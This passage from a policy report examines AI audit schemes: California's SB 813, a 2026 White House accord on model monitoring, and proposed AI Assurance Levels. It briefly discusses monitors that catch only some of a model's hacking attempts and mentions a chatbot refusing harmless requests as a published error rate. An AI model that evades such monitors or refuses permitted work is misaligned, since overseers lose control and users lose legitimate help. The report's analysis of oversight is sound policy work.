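If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the briefing, the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear. A judge would have good reason to ask what the auditor tested, because an audit of a company's cybersecurity is little evidence of whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

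SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could reuse it after a gap analysis. Since ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, one gap would be the lack of evidence about how the company's models behave.

An executive order of 18 September sped up the timetable. The criteria for the higher credential are due by 1 May 2027. The briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date for opening the register, so auditors should check the order itself.

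### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee check that the monitoring works.

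The accord prescribes no test method and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, establishes no common auditor. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls function as intended, so the result depends on what the company intended. If a company designed a monitor to catch 60% of its models' hacking attempts and the monitor did so, the auditor could report that the control worked, though the public might be more interested in the 40% it missed.

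Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories plan to "meet regularly to establish standards". These companies would then write the criteria for their own audits. The law firm also warns of antitrust problems, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

Some deadlines followed in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic:

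| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. That may be useful if the auditor points out weak standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards and then assesses whether they work would be checking their own advice, which California's rules on independence are meant to prevent.

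Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from the requirements she recommends. Her criticism is still reasonable, since the accord, as Business Standard describes it, leaves companies free to choose their own auditors and methods.

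Accreditation would solve only part of the problem, because an honest, well-qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest can still use a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group that doesn't sell certificates, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

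### Levels that describe the audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels indicate how much confidence people can have in an auditor's conclusions:

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for leading models in general |
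| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues prescribe no particular behavioural test at any level. They leave the metrics and criteria to auditors, because a company could choose criteria it will meet. Two audits at AAL-2 may therefore have tested different things. The proposal also recommends a standard report, from which readers could see such differences.

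These levels would be easy to misuse in advertising, because a higher level doesn't mean that a model is safer. An auditor could be very confident that a model is dangerous, while a safe model might have had only a basic audit. Buyers who know iBeta's levels could be especially confused, because a higher level there means that the product resisted harder attacks. An advertisement that mentions an assurance level should therefore also give the auditor's conclusion.

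Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could gain from it. UL Solutions tests and certifies products, and AI Underwriting Company helped launch a joint offering with an accountants' association that includes certification for AI agents. Their employees contributed as individuals, and Brundage and colleagues state that authorship doesn't imply an employer's endorsement. The proposal also recommends two things that auditors might dislike, a body to supervise them with power to revoke their accreditation, and research into ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

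### Wording a claim

None of the schemes supports a general claim that an AI system is safe, but each could support something more modest:

| Scheme | Behavioural test it prescribes | A claim it could support | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta's Level 2 | ISO/IEC 30107-3, with attacks at iBeta's level | "Version 6.3.0 resisted 1,500 attacks on two phones" | "Nobody can fool our system" |
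| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios, with no minimum | "An independent auditor calculated these ratios" | "Our hiring tool is unbiased" |
| BSI's performance assessment | No named benchmark or public pass mark | "BSI tested this application and reported these results" | "BSI certifies that our chatbot is accurate" |
| BSI's risk management assessment | None | "BSI assessed how we manage this product's risks" | "BSI approved our chatbot's answers" |
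| California's laws | None | "A registered auditor assessed these controls" | "California approved our model" |
| White House accord | None | "An outside auditor assessed these controls" | "The government tested our model" |
| AI Assurance Levels | None | "An auditor reached this conclusion at AAL-2" | "Our model has AAL-2 safety" |

A standard for chatbot tests could include required wording for advertisements. If the certifier used the ordinary rule that a result must not exceed the limit, the bank could write: "In March 2027, an accredited laboratory tested version 3.2 of our chatbot in English with SafeReply. The chatbot gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the prompts, within the regulator's limit of 5%, and refused 2% of harmless requests. This result expires when we change the model, and in March 2028 at the latest."

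This wording is much less attractive than "certified safe", so companies will probably shorten it. The certifier should therefore publish every certificate in full, as iBeta does with its letters, and mark those that have expired. The published certificates should include both error rates, so that a buyer doesn't have to ask the company for the less flattering one.
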